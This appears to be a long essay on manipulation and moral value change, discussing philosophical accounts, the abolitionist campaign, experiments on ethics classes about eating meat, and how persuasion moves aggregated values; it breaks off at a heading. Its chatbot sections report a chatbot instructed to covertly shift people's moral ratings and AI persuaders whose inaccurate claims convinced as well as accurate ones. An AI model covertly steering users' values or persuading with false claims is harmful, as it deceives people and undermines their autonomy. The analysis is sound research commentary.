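Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether her method reveals any reasons that person may have for it. The lecturer was not manipulating her students if she chose the film to show them what happens to the animals they eat, but she was if she would have used it simply because it works, whatever it showed them. Using grades to get agreement would also count as manipulation, because a grade reveals nothing about pigs.

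This account doesn't require an intention to mislead, which makes it easier to apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever gets more people to vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm doesn't intend to mislead anyone, but it selects content without regard to voters' reasons.

Cohen, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which has typical features but no necessary ones. These features include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and departing from what people expect in the situation. The more of them an influence has, the closer it comes to operating a person like a machine. The film exploits revulsion, and it has an unwanted effect on students who would rather keep their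 taste for bacon. But the lecturer is open about it, and people who take an ethics course expect some disturbing material. The film is therefore towards the innocent end of Cohen's scale, which has no sharp line between manipulation and other influence.

The table gives the verdicts on whether each part of the week is manipulation.

| Account | One-sided article | Footage | Discussion | Graded essays |
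|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason, taken loosely | No | Yes | No | If marks reward agreement |
| Hidden influence | If she calls it balanced | No | If she steers it secretly | No |
| Trickery | If she thinks the missing replies matter | If she thinks it misleading | If she argues in bad faith | No |
| Pressure | No | No | If dissent is costly | If students think agreement pays |
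| Mistake Account | If students take it for the whole case | If it makes them misjudge | If it misleads them or wears them down | If students give in against their better judgement |
| Careless influence | If she cares only that it works | If she cares only that it works | If she cares only that it works | If she uses marks to get agreement |
| Cluster concept | Slightly | Somewhat | Hardly | Somewhat |

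Many of these verdicts depend on things that a visitor at the back of the room could not see. Noggle admitted in 1996 that to know whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, one has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, and what effect Smith expects to have. He concluded that teaching people to feel guilty about their own manipulations would be better than setting up a system of punishment. An AI that reads survey answers is much worse placed than the visitor to know what someone like Smith thinks and expects.

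The verdicts also depend on how much of the course one considers. A one-sided article doesn't mislead students if the lecturer assigns one arguing the other side the following week.

The disinformation campaign is an easier case. Inventing accident figures is manipulation on the hidden-influence, trickery and mistake accounts. It is also careless influence, since people who make up figures do not care whether they are revealing a real reason. The pressure and bypassing accounts are poorly suited to identifying it, but a course that gave the second rider true figures and honest arguments would not be manipulation on any of the accounts. Designers could therefore exclude fabrication without first settling what manipulation is. Barnhill recommends something similar for applied ethics, where she thinks agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that worries people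 and asking whether it really is a problem.

### How wrong manipulation is

Even if the lecturer does manipulate her students, by assigning an article she knows is weak but persuasive, she might be justified. Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. A standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing the location of a hidden bomb.

One alternative is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it is wrong to some extent but other considerations can outweigh the wrong. There is then always a reason against manipulation, so the interrogator and the lecturer should each use an honest method if one would work. Another view is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, and that the presumption fails completely in some settings. On this view, a playwright who works on the audience's emotions or a footballer who feints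 does nothing wrong, even to some extent.

Marcia Baron combines these views. She thinks that the presumption against manipulation sometimes fails and that, where it holds, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong. According to his publisher's description, Noggle holds that manipulation is always presumptively immoral but can be justified in extreme situations. A week's class on meat doesn't sound like an extreme situation, though the lecturer may think it is because of the number of animals harmed.

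*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to think manipulation is wrong: it fails to respect people's autonomy, and it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who know less. The second reason is weaker when the influence concerns what people owe to others. A student knows better than her lecturer what she likes to eat, but she may know less about what pigs feel. The first reason is complicated too, because manipulation can leave someone more autonomous overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her ability to reflect critically.

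In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that some manipulation involves no deception, some no exploitation and some no disrespect for autonomy, so none of these can make manipulation wrong in itself. He also denies that it is fundamentally bad, because it helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. In his book he says that manipulation is "not even typically bad", and that it seems typically bad only because the most extreme examples are bad. In *On Manipulation in Politics*, Cohen (2025) expects some manipulation to remain even in a realistic political utopia.

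If Cohen is right, Baum hardly needs his broad definition, since some manipulation would be good in something close to the ordinary sense of the word. But Cohen reaches this conclusion partly by counting a lot of harmless tact as manipulation, and a philosopher with a narrower concept could agree that the tact is harmless without calling it manipulation. Cohen's argument does not excuse the invented accident figures, which are plainly deceptive.

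### Children

Most of these accounts fit people who can weigh reasons, but a two-year-old who bites her brother has to be stopped long before she can follow an argument about it. Klenk notes that parents may pick whatever method gets a young child to behave, without caring whether it reveals a reason. This makes them manipulators on his definition, though he suspects that their behavior is often permissible.

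People who object to how adults shape children's values usually call it indoctrination. Philosophers of education have tried to identify indoctrination by the teacher's methods, her intentions or the kind of doctrine she teaches. If indoctrination instead means getting a pupil to hold a belief independently of the reasons for it, then teaching a true belief can be indoctrination too. All early moral teaching would then seem to count, because small children cannot hold moral beliefs for good reasons.

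In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), the philosopher Michael Hand separates moral formation, which gives children habits, feelings and intentions, from moral inquiry, which examines whether moral rules are justified. Praise, punishment and example can train a child not to bite without giving her any belief about why biting is wrong. Hand thinks indoctrination concerns how people hold beliefs, so he doesn't count this training as indoctrination. Later, in moral inquiry, he thinks teachers may be directive, aiming to persuade pupils of a particular conclusion, when they can show pupils a sound justification for the rule. Where reasonable people disagree about the justification, he thinks teachers should present the arguments and leave the conclusion open.

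Hand thinks that some basic rules meet this standard. People are roughly equal in power, have limited sympathy for each other and compete for scarce resources, so without shared rules they would keep falling into conflict. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept and help enforce rules against killing, stealing and lying, and rules that require people to be fair and to help those in need. This argument doesn't support a rule against eating meat, so a schoolteacher who followed Hand would probably have to find a second article that argues the other side.

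John White, another philosopher of education, replied to Hand in *Moral Education and Education in Altruism* (2016). White had long favoured raising children to care about other people's good over teaching them a code of moral rules. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about who deserves consideration. Concern for others can extend to anyone, but the need to avoid conflict gives people less reason to consider those who can't retaliate, such as pigs or people who will be born in a hundred years.

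Hand could answer that a teacher who leaves a question open does not deny anyone's claims. But his theory is not purely about method, because what a teacher may do depends on which moral rules have a sound justification, and someone has to judge which rules do.

### The campaign against the slave trade

In the 1780s, many people in Britain would have said that reasonable people disagreed about the slave trade. A student essay contributed to the campaign that changed this. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson entered a Latin essay competition at the University of Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He entered hoping to win, but what he read appalled him, and he spent much of his life fighting slavery. In 1787 he helped found the London committee that led the campaign against the trade.

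The campaigners argued in pamphlets, sermons and Parliament, but they didn't rely on argument alone. Clarkson gathered testimony from sailors and showed people shackles and thumbscrews. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in 1789. Campaigners circulated a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed hundreds of people lying side by side on its decks. In 1791 William Fox wrote a pamphlet urging people to give up West Indian sugar. He calculated how many lives a family could save by doing so, and compared using a pound of sugar to consuming two ounces of human flesh. Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people stopped using sugar. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

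Much of this was honest by Noggle's standard. The plan of the *Brookes* appealed to people's feelings, but it showed fewer captives than the ship had carried on some earlier voyages. Fox's line about human flesh was counsel if he thought disgust was the right response to slave-grown sugar, though it was manipulation under the loose version of the bypassing-reason test.

Equiano's book is a harder case. The scholar Vincent Carretta found records that give Equiano's birthplace as South Carolina, though other scholars defend his account. If the records are right, Equiano invented his African childhood, and one of the campaign's most powerful works was partly a deception in a cause that almost everyone now thinks was just.

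The boycott was a different kind of influence because it put pressure on people, even if the boycotters had good arguments. It threatened sugar sellers' income and probably made things awkward for anyone who still took sugar in their tea.

In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), a lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that good arguments were not enough on their own, because people with power over others tend to reason in their own favour and can remain unmoved. She gives much of the credit for abolition to contention, the many ways in which people press moral claims in public, from petitions and boycotts to revolts by enslaved people. She thinks contention can correct moral reasoning as well as overpower opponents, because it makes the powerful face claims they had been able to ignore.

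One campaign cannot prove this, because historians also credit economic changes and the politics of the war with France, and nobody can know how the 1790s would have gone without the boycott. But if Anderson is right, a rule that allowed only rational persuasion would have allowed the pamphlets but excluded much of what made people act on them. An AI following British values under such a rule might have approved of the slave trade for longer.

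Allowing pressure and emotional appeals would have helped the abolitionists' opponents too. Planters and merchants also published pamphlets and found witnesses, some of whom told Parliament that slaves were well treated. A test of method would rule out the witnesses who were lying but could easily pass those who believed what they said, just as Noggle's account clears the sincere racist of manipulation.

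## How far classes, arguments and chatbots change moral values

Classes and chatbot conversations are easier to study than the campaign against the slave trade, because researchers can assign them to some people and compare those people with others who got something else. The best evidence on ethics teaching is about meat, the topic of the imagined lecturer's week, because researchers can use campus till records to check what students buy as well as what they say.

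There was good reason to expect an hour of ethics teaching to have little effect on behaviour, since a whole career in ethics had made no visible difference. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust had compared ethics professors with other professors on things like giving to charity, answering students' emails, stealing library books and keeping in touch with their mothers, and the ethicists behaved no better. Philosophy professors were also much more likely than others to say that eating meat is bad, yet they reported eating it about as often.

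### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel predicted this when he ran an experiment with two philosophers who expected the opposite. One of them was Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* the primatologist Jane Goodall credits with making her a vegetarian. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group spent a week studying the ethics of eating meat, and the other spent it studying the ethics of giving to charity.

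The meat group read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The charity group read an article by Singer, had a similar discussion and could watch a film about hunger. About a week later, both groups received the same anonymous questionnaire.

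In the meat group, 43 per cent agreed that "eating the meat of factory farmed animals is unethical", compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases by the 495 students who had paid for food with their student cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger. In both groups, 52 per cent of these purchases contained meat before the class. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group, so Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong.

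Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. The researchers went through every purchase by the 38 students who bought the least meat after the class and found only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had bought no meat beforehand either. Instead, many students seem to have cut down on meat a little. The effect lasted at least several weeks, though there were too few receipts to say much about how it changed over time.

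Students' moral views on meat only weakly predicted whether they bought it. The correlation between calling factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was −0.13, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. The class may therefore have changed some students' diets without changing their moral views. A student who already thought eating meat was wrong might have made a plan to eat less of it, and another might have lost their taste for it. An AI designer who inferred people's values from their purchases would see a different change from one who asked them about their values.

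The experiment had several weaknesses. Students enrolled without knowing which topic their discussion group would cover, but the researchers came close to assigning them at random only in the spring courses. The teaching assistants chose their topic, and everyone who taught the meat class was a vegetarian. The assistants may also have differed in skill, since agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 per cent among one assistant's students to 59 per cent among another's.

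The researchers had not planned to use the receipts, so they could not register that analysis in advance. They did register a test of behaviour that used $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Ten per cent of the students who redeemed a voucher bought a vegetarian meal, whichever class they had taken. But only a third of students redeemed their vouchers, which was too few to detect a moderate effect.

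### An argument for giving that may have backfired

The answers about luxuries suggest that students did not fill in the questionnaire to please their teachers. Singer's article argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life, so a charity group trying to please should have condemned such spending. Instead, the charity group was less inclined than the meat group to say that they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries, averaging −0.33 on a scale from −3 to +3, against 0.04 for the meat group. The charity group was also slightly more accepting of such spending when asked whether it was unethical or something to feel guilty about, but those differences could be due to chance.

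Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge to their spending. Singer also counts restaurant meals as luxuries, so his readers may have had a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up. The meat class may instead have changed its students, by making them more willing to give up pleasures in general. The experiment had no group that studied neither topic, so it can't show which group changed. It also didn't measure what anyone gave to charity.

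### Argument or footage

The meat class combined an argument with a film, a discussion and a vegetarian teacher. To test whether the film caused the class's effect, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer gave the Rachels article to 730 students in three courses (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023). Half of the discussion groups began with the film. In the others, the researchers encouraged the teaching assistants to keep the discussion fairly unemotional. Most of the assistants ate meat, unlike the earlier teacher.

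The film made no detectable difference to what students said. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35 to 51 per cent in the groups that saw it and from 37 to 56 per cent in the groups that did not. At the end of the class, the assistants left the room and students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Of the students who saw the film, 36 per cent pledged, compared with 41 per cent of those who did not, a difference that could also be due to chance.

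The receipts were less clear. The table gives the percentage of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat in the two experiments.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, charity class | 52 | 52 |
| 2020, meat class with optional film | 52 | 45 |
| 2023, neither class nor film | 52 | 53 |
| 2023, meat class without film | 50 | 47 |
| 2023, meat class with film | 51 | 37 |

The fall from 50 to 47 per cent without the film could easily be due to chance. When the researchers also counted snacks and drinks, meat fell from 30 to 25 per cent of purchases without the film and from 30 to 21 per cent with it. The fall without the film was only just statistically significant. But they had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class, too few to establish that the film made a difference. If it did, it changed what students ate without changing what they said about the ethics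 of eating meat, which is a little worrying for anyone who hopes such films work by giving people reasons.

The follow-up shows fairly well that the film isn't needed to change opinions, but it doesn't show that the argument changed them. Rachels's article also contains facts about farms, and students heard what their classmates thought. Pledge rates ranged from 5 per cent in one discussion group to 79 per cent in another. One assistant reported that before she could leave the room, a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

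The teacher's example may also have mattered. Across these three courses and four earlier ones, 39 per cent of students with an openly vegetarian assistant pledged, compared with 22 per cent of those with an openly meat-eating one. The imagined lecturer's openness about her views may therefore put some pressure on students. But such pressure can't be the whole explanation, because students of openly meat-eating assistants also became more critical of eating meat, and meat purchases fell about as much under meat-eating assistants as under vegetarian ones.

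Unlike the first experiment, the follow-up measured the opinions only of students who took the meat class. Part of the rise might therefore have come from something else that happened in the five or six weeks between the two questionnaires, or just from answering the same questions twice.

### A lecture on climate and health

Another trial followed students for much longer. In *Environmental Awareness and Consumer Behavior*, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas-Bustamante (2017) registered a plan to randomly choose which courses at Occidental College in California would hear a 50-minute talk about meat and the climate. Ten economics classes took part, and the control classes heard about economic inequality instead.

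*Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) tracked the meals of 213 students and found that a talk lowered the share of meals containing meat by 5.6 percentage points over three years. The talk spent about 25 minutes on greenhouse gases and 20 on health, and included videos and a game about the carbon footprints of foods. Students also got a list of the plant-based meals in the college dining halls, and at the end the speaker urged them to eat less meat.

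That figure is a difference in differences, meaning the change in the lecture group minus the change in the control group. This was necessary because the groups already differed before the talk, when 59 per cent of the lecture group's meals contained meat, against 66 per cent of the control group's. Subtracting corrects for a constant gap, but not for groups whose meat-eating would have changed by different amounts without the lecture. With only ten classes, it is quite possible that chance assignment produced such groups. Some students also graduated during the study, so only 145 of the 213 bought meals in all three years.

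Accounts of how long the effect lasted differ somewhat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues write that in the trial's first year, meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the lecture group's purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, a briefing on the same first-year results, says the change in diet remained statistically significant throughout that year. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2023), in a summary with the same title as the three-year paper, reports "no signs of reversal".

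These statements could all be true if the control group ate more meat over time, because the effect is measured against that group. The talk would then have prevented a rise in meat eating rather than caused a lasting fall. That would still be a remarkable result for a 50-minute talk, but it is not obviously a change in moral values, because students who heard that Americans eat three times as much meat as experts consider healthy might have cut down only for their own health.

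### A chatbot that argued both ways

The meat classes and the climate talk each pushed students in only one direction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, researchers at the University of Hong Kong had a chatbot push the same people in both directions. The 53 participants rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a judge takes on a criminal case although the defendant is his friend. In another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him.

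After rating each scenario, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. Half of the conversations were about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The other half were about the scenario, and the chatbot was instructed to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5 without revealing this aim. It was told to lower ratings by bringing up things such as the person's motives and whether the harm could be undone, and to raise them by bringing up foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. Participants rated the scenario again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them rated it once more about two weeks later.

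| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ratings, chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| High ratings, chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The sample was small, with 53 young people from one university, and only 26 of them contributed to the result for strictness. The researchers also picked scenarios that people find moderately immoral, which leave the most room for judgments to change. Someone who changes her mind about the pilot's father has not necessarily changed what the paper calls her "core moral values". Participants' views on how much punishment the person deserved changed less, and less consistently.

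### The effect sizes

The paper reports very large effects, measured by Cohen's *d*, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is large. For the push towards strictness, the effect after two weeks is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the main text.

Neither figure fits the rest of the results. The standard test for a change within the same $n$ people computes

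$$t = \frac{\text{average change}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of their individual changes. The 26 people's low ratings rose by an average of 1.481 points over the two weeks. If $s$ is 2.269, then $t$ is 3.33, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0027 of seeing so large a change by chance. The researchers made three comparisons and used a correction that multiplies this by three, which gives 0.008, exactly the value they report. An effect size of 2.269 would have made $t$ about 11.6 and the probability minute.

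The other effect sizes in the same analysis match in much the same way, so the published figures are probably standard deviations printed in place of effect sizes, and 2.069 is probably a misprint. Dividing the average changes by these standard deviations gives an effect of about 0.8 just after the push towards strictness and 0.65 two weeks later. For the push towards leniency, the effect is about 0.6 at both times. These effects are still fairly large, but they give little support to the paper's claim that the effects strengthened over the two weeks.

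### How much judgements move without persuasion

People's moral judgements also change when nobody is trying to change them. Someone who rates a scenario 8, partly because she is in a bad mood, will probably rate it closer to her usual level next time. This is called regression to the mean. It is a serious problem here because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the directions they would tend to move anyway.

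Ratings hardly moved on average after the neutral conversations, and the researchers conclude that moral judgements are generally stable. But the average can conceal changes in opposite directions. In neutral cases that started above 5, ratings had fallen by the two-week follow-up, while in those that started below 5 they had risen a little. Participants' proportional changes had a standard deviation of 9 per cent just after the neutral conversations and 30 per cent two weeks later. Judgements about such scenarios therefore seem steady over five minutes but much less so over two weeks.

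The study's main measure of persuasion counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive after a conversation about the scenario. After a neutral conversation, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, wherever the rating started. Regression to the mean therefore inflates the persuasion score but largely cancels out in the neutral score. After two weeks, the persuasion score was 0.158 and the neutral score was 0.030. The difference was barely statistically significant, and regression might explain all of it.

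A fairer comparison, in the supplement, is between ratings that started on the same side of 5. Just after the conversations, only the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from neutral conversations fell, while those that the chatbot had already lowered stayed the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted.

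But it also means that the other ratings were catching up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the ratings start at 7.5. The chatbot immediately lowers one set to 7, where it stays, while the rest drift down to 7 by themselves within two weeks. The persuasion would seem to have lasted fully, but by then the ratings would be the same as if nobody had talked to the chatbot. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare the total change in each set over the two weeks, which they do not report.

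The cause of the immediate change is also unclear, because the neutral conversations were about cats. Thinking about the judge and his friend for five minutes might moderate extreme views on its own. A chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

The researchers also say that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. They infer this from ratings of how likeable and convincing the two kinds of chatbot were, which did not detectably differ. But a customer can find a car salesman likeable and convincing while knowing that he wants to sell a car, and the paper doesn't report asking participants whether they thought the chatbot was trying to change their minds. The chatbot hid its aim, as instructed, which makes it a plausible case of manipulation on the hidden-influence account, but this doesn't show that participants were fooled.

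### AI against expert persuaders

A much larger project gives stronger evidence of how persuasive chatbots are, though it tested opinions on policy and gifts to charity rather than moral values. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

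| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it.

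The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs, those that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive.

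Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. The researchers did not assign some persuaders to lie, so these are only associations, but they give little reason to expect audiences to filter out falsehoods by themselves.

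In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than people who had a non-political chat, while professional fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, whereas students read Singer's argument that their luxuries were wrong. This difference might explain why the AI raised donations while the article may have backfired, but giving away pennies from an unexpected bonus is also easier than giving up restaurant meals.

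Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation thus has at most a small lasting effect, though people who talk to chatbots every day might not have time to return to their earlier views between conversations.

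Given these results, it is surprising that the climate talk's effect lasted three years. Repetition might explain it, since students choose meals every day and can form a habit, whereas few people often get to act on their opinion of a policy. Or the talk's effect may be smaller than it seems. Most people in all these experiments changed only a little or not at all. The meat classes raised the share of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical by 14 to 17 percentage points, or roughly one student in six or seven. The second rider on the country road, who halves the speed he thinks right, would be unusually easy to persuade. The effect of smaller shifts on a group's result depends on the rule for combining its members' views.

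### Whether people changed for the better

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether any of these changes was an improvement. The Hong Kong chatbot's side depended on the participant's first rating, so it could argue for leniency with one person and strictness with another about the same scenario. If the right answer lies in the middle, both might have ended up closer to it, but nothing in the chatbot's instructions depended on what the right answer was. This is close to what Klenk calls careless influence, even though many of the considerations the chatbot raised were relevant.

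Schwitzgebel and colleagues had reason to think their students changed for the better. They chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that typical North Americans would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. But the experiment did not test whether those philosophers are right, so a reader who thinks they are wrong can accept all the results and still conclude that the class made students' values worse.

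Good changes do not always outlast bad ones. Psychologists find that attitudes tend to last longer when people have thought them through. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore thought the AI's effects might fade faster than the humans', since its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of objections. But the AI kept 14 per cent of its effect and the humans kept 5 per cent of theirs. False beliefs can also last for years if nobody corrects them, so the second rider might believe the invented accident figures for the rest of his life.

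Reflective equilibrium suggests that a new view is better tested by further information and argument than by the passage of time. An experiment could come closer to this test by giving people the best replies to whatever persuaded them, or telling them which claims were false, and then asking for their views again.

Students in the meat classes read only one side of the argument, but the teaching assistants raised objections in the discussion. Opinion still shifted, even in the follow-up, where most of the assistants ate meat. This is some evidence that the students were responding to reasons, though its strength depends on how well the assistants argued the other side, which the researchers did not measure.

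## How changes in individual values move the aggregate

Suppose a course or a campaign reaches a share $p$ of the population and moves each person it reaches by $d$ on some numerical scale, while everyone else stays put. If designers combine values by taking the mean, the result moves by

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} = p \times d$$

Five riders and residents say a car should go 70, 60, 40, 30 and 30 km/h on the country road, a mean of 46. The ethics course reaches one of them and lowers that person's answer by 30 km/h, so the mean falls by 6, to 40. Lowering everyone's answer by 6 km/h would have had the same effect on the mean.

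The median is less predictable. The course lowers it by 10, from 40 to 30. But if the second rider's preferred speed had dropped only from 60 to 45, the median would have stayed at 40, because it depends on how many people are on each side of it, not how far away they are. For the same reason, he could not push it below 30 even if his preferred speed dropped to zero.

In a large population with smoothly spread answers, a small shift among a random share of people moves the median by about $p \times d$ as well. But if a campaign turns a random 20 per cent of people into extremists, the mean can move a long way, while the median moves only to the answer that used to be at the 62.5th percentile. A campaign that took its 20 per cent entirely from people on the opposite side of the median from the extreme could move it to the 70th. Unlike the mean, which depends only on the total movement, the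 median depends on whom a campaign reaches.

### The threshold for a majority

With a majority vote, teaching may not change the result until it has raised support to a majority. Suppose 45 per cent of a population support some view, and a class raises support by 14 percentage points among those who take it, as the class on eating meat did. If teachers reach a share $p$ of the population, support is $45 + 14p$ per cent. It reaches 50 per cent when $p = 5/14$, so teachers have to reach about 36 per cent of the population.

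This assumes that the effect is uniform and lasts. If the meat class dissuaded nobody, it persuaded about one in five of the 71 per cent who would otherwise not have agreed. Perhaps that rate, rather than the 14-point gain, would carry over to a new population. With 55 per cent still unconvinced, the class would then gain only 11 points, and teachers would have to reach 46 per cent of people. If they could identify the unconvinced and teach only them, they would have to reach about 25 per cent of people.

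Whether the effect fades makes a bigger difference. The AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues studied had only about 14 per cent of their original effect after several months. If the class's effect faded as much, it would fall from 14 points to 2, and teaching the whole population would leave support at 47 per cent. A short campaign to influence an AI would therefore have the most effect just before the designers measure people's values.

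Other rules have thresholds in other places. Anthropic's researchers scored statements for their public constitution by multiplying the agreement rates of the opinion groups, and a statement needed 0.723 to be included. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of a large group and 75 per cent of a small one agree with a statement. It scores 0.675 and fails. To pass, it needs agreement to rise by about 5 points in the small group or about 6 in the large one. If the small group is a quarter of the participants, a persuader has to convert 1.3 per cent of all participants when working only on the small group, compared with 4.8 per cent when working only on the large one. Because the rule lets a minority keep statements out, its members are the most useful people to persuade.

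### Lying about one's values

People can also change the result without changing anyone's values, by misreporting their own. The usual example is tactical voting. In one of Baum's examples, a voter's favourite option has no chance and two others are tied for the lead, so she votes for whichever of the two she prefers.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this temptation is very hard to remove. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, sets out, applies to voting rules that meet four conditions:

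- The rule always picks a single winner.
- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- Chance plays no role.

Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins, or open to tactical voting, meaning that in at least one situation some voter gets a result she prefers by misstating her ranking. The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common.

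An AI does not avoid the problem by watching what people do instead of asking them to vote. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived his result about voting from a more general one about games, in which players' actions of any kind lead to an outcome. In any non-trivial game, at least one player could have preferences for which no action is best whatever the others do. A rider who knows that the AI learns from his driving can drive faster than he likes in order to raise the default speed.

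Dropping one of the four conditions can remove the incentive to lie, as in a majority vote between two options. Drawing one ballot at random and following it also removes the incentive, though few people would want an AI to settle important questions that way. Persuasion still works under a random draw, and it doesn't have to reach a threshold to have an effect. Converting 5 per cent of voters to an option raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points.

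### A rule that stops lying but not persuasion

A less drastic way out is to restrict the rankings that voters may hold. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be lined up so that each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Preferences over speed limits are an example. The economist Hervé Moulin showed that with such preferences, nobody gains by lying under a median rule (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*).

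Suppose five voters have ideal points of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median is 5. The voter at 8 would like a higher result, but she gains nothing by misreporting, because reporting 10 leaves the median at 5 and reporting a number below 5 lowers it. But if she persuades the voter at 5 to move to 7, the ideal points become 2, 3, 7, 7 and 8, and the median rises to 7.

| | Mean | Median |
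|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 5 | 5 |
| The voter at 8 reports 10 | 5.4 | 5 |
| The voter at 2 comes to hold 4 | 5.4 | 5 |
| The voter at 5 comes to hold 7 | 5.4 | 7 |

In this example, the rule that makes lying pointless is also five times as sensitive as the mean to persuading the right person. Moulin's result still holds, because the persuaded voter holds 7 and reports it honestly. The result guarantees that people gain nothing by misreporting their values, whether those values came from an ethics course or from invented accident figures.

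No rule would remove the problem entirely. If changes in people's sincere values could never alter the result, the AI would not be following society's values. Designers can choose only how sensitive the result is to these changes and whose changes can affect it.

Even the protection against lying can fail if people submit whole rankings instead of ideal points, because they can submit rankings that are not single-peaked. List and colleagues mention later work that found opportunities for this kind of tactical voting. This work doesn't contradict Moulin, who assumed that all the reported preferences were single-peaked too.

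Baum treats tactical voting as only one of many kinds of manipulation, and regrets that social choice theorists have concentrated on it and on other theoretical questions about combining preferences. The median example supports his concern, because a designer who read only that literature might choose the median to guard against tactical voting and thereby give people more reason to persuade the voter in the middle.

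### The price of a changed vote

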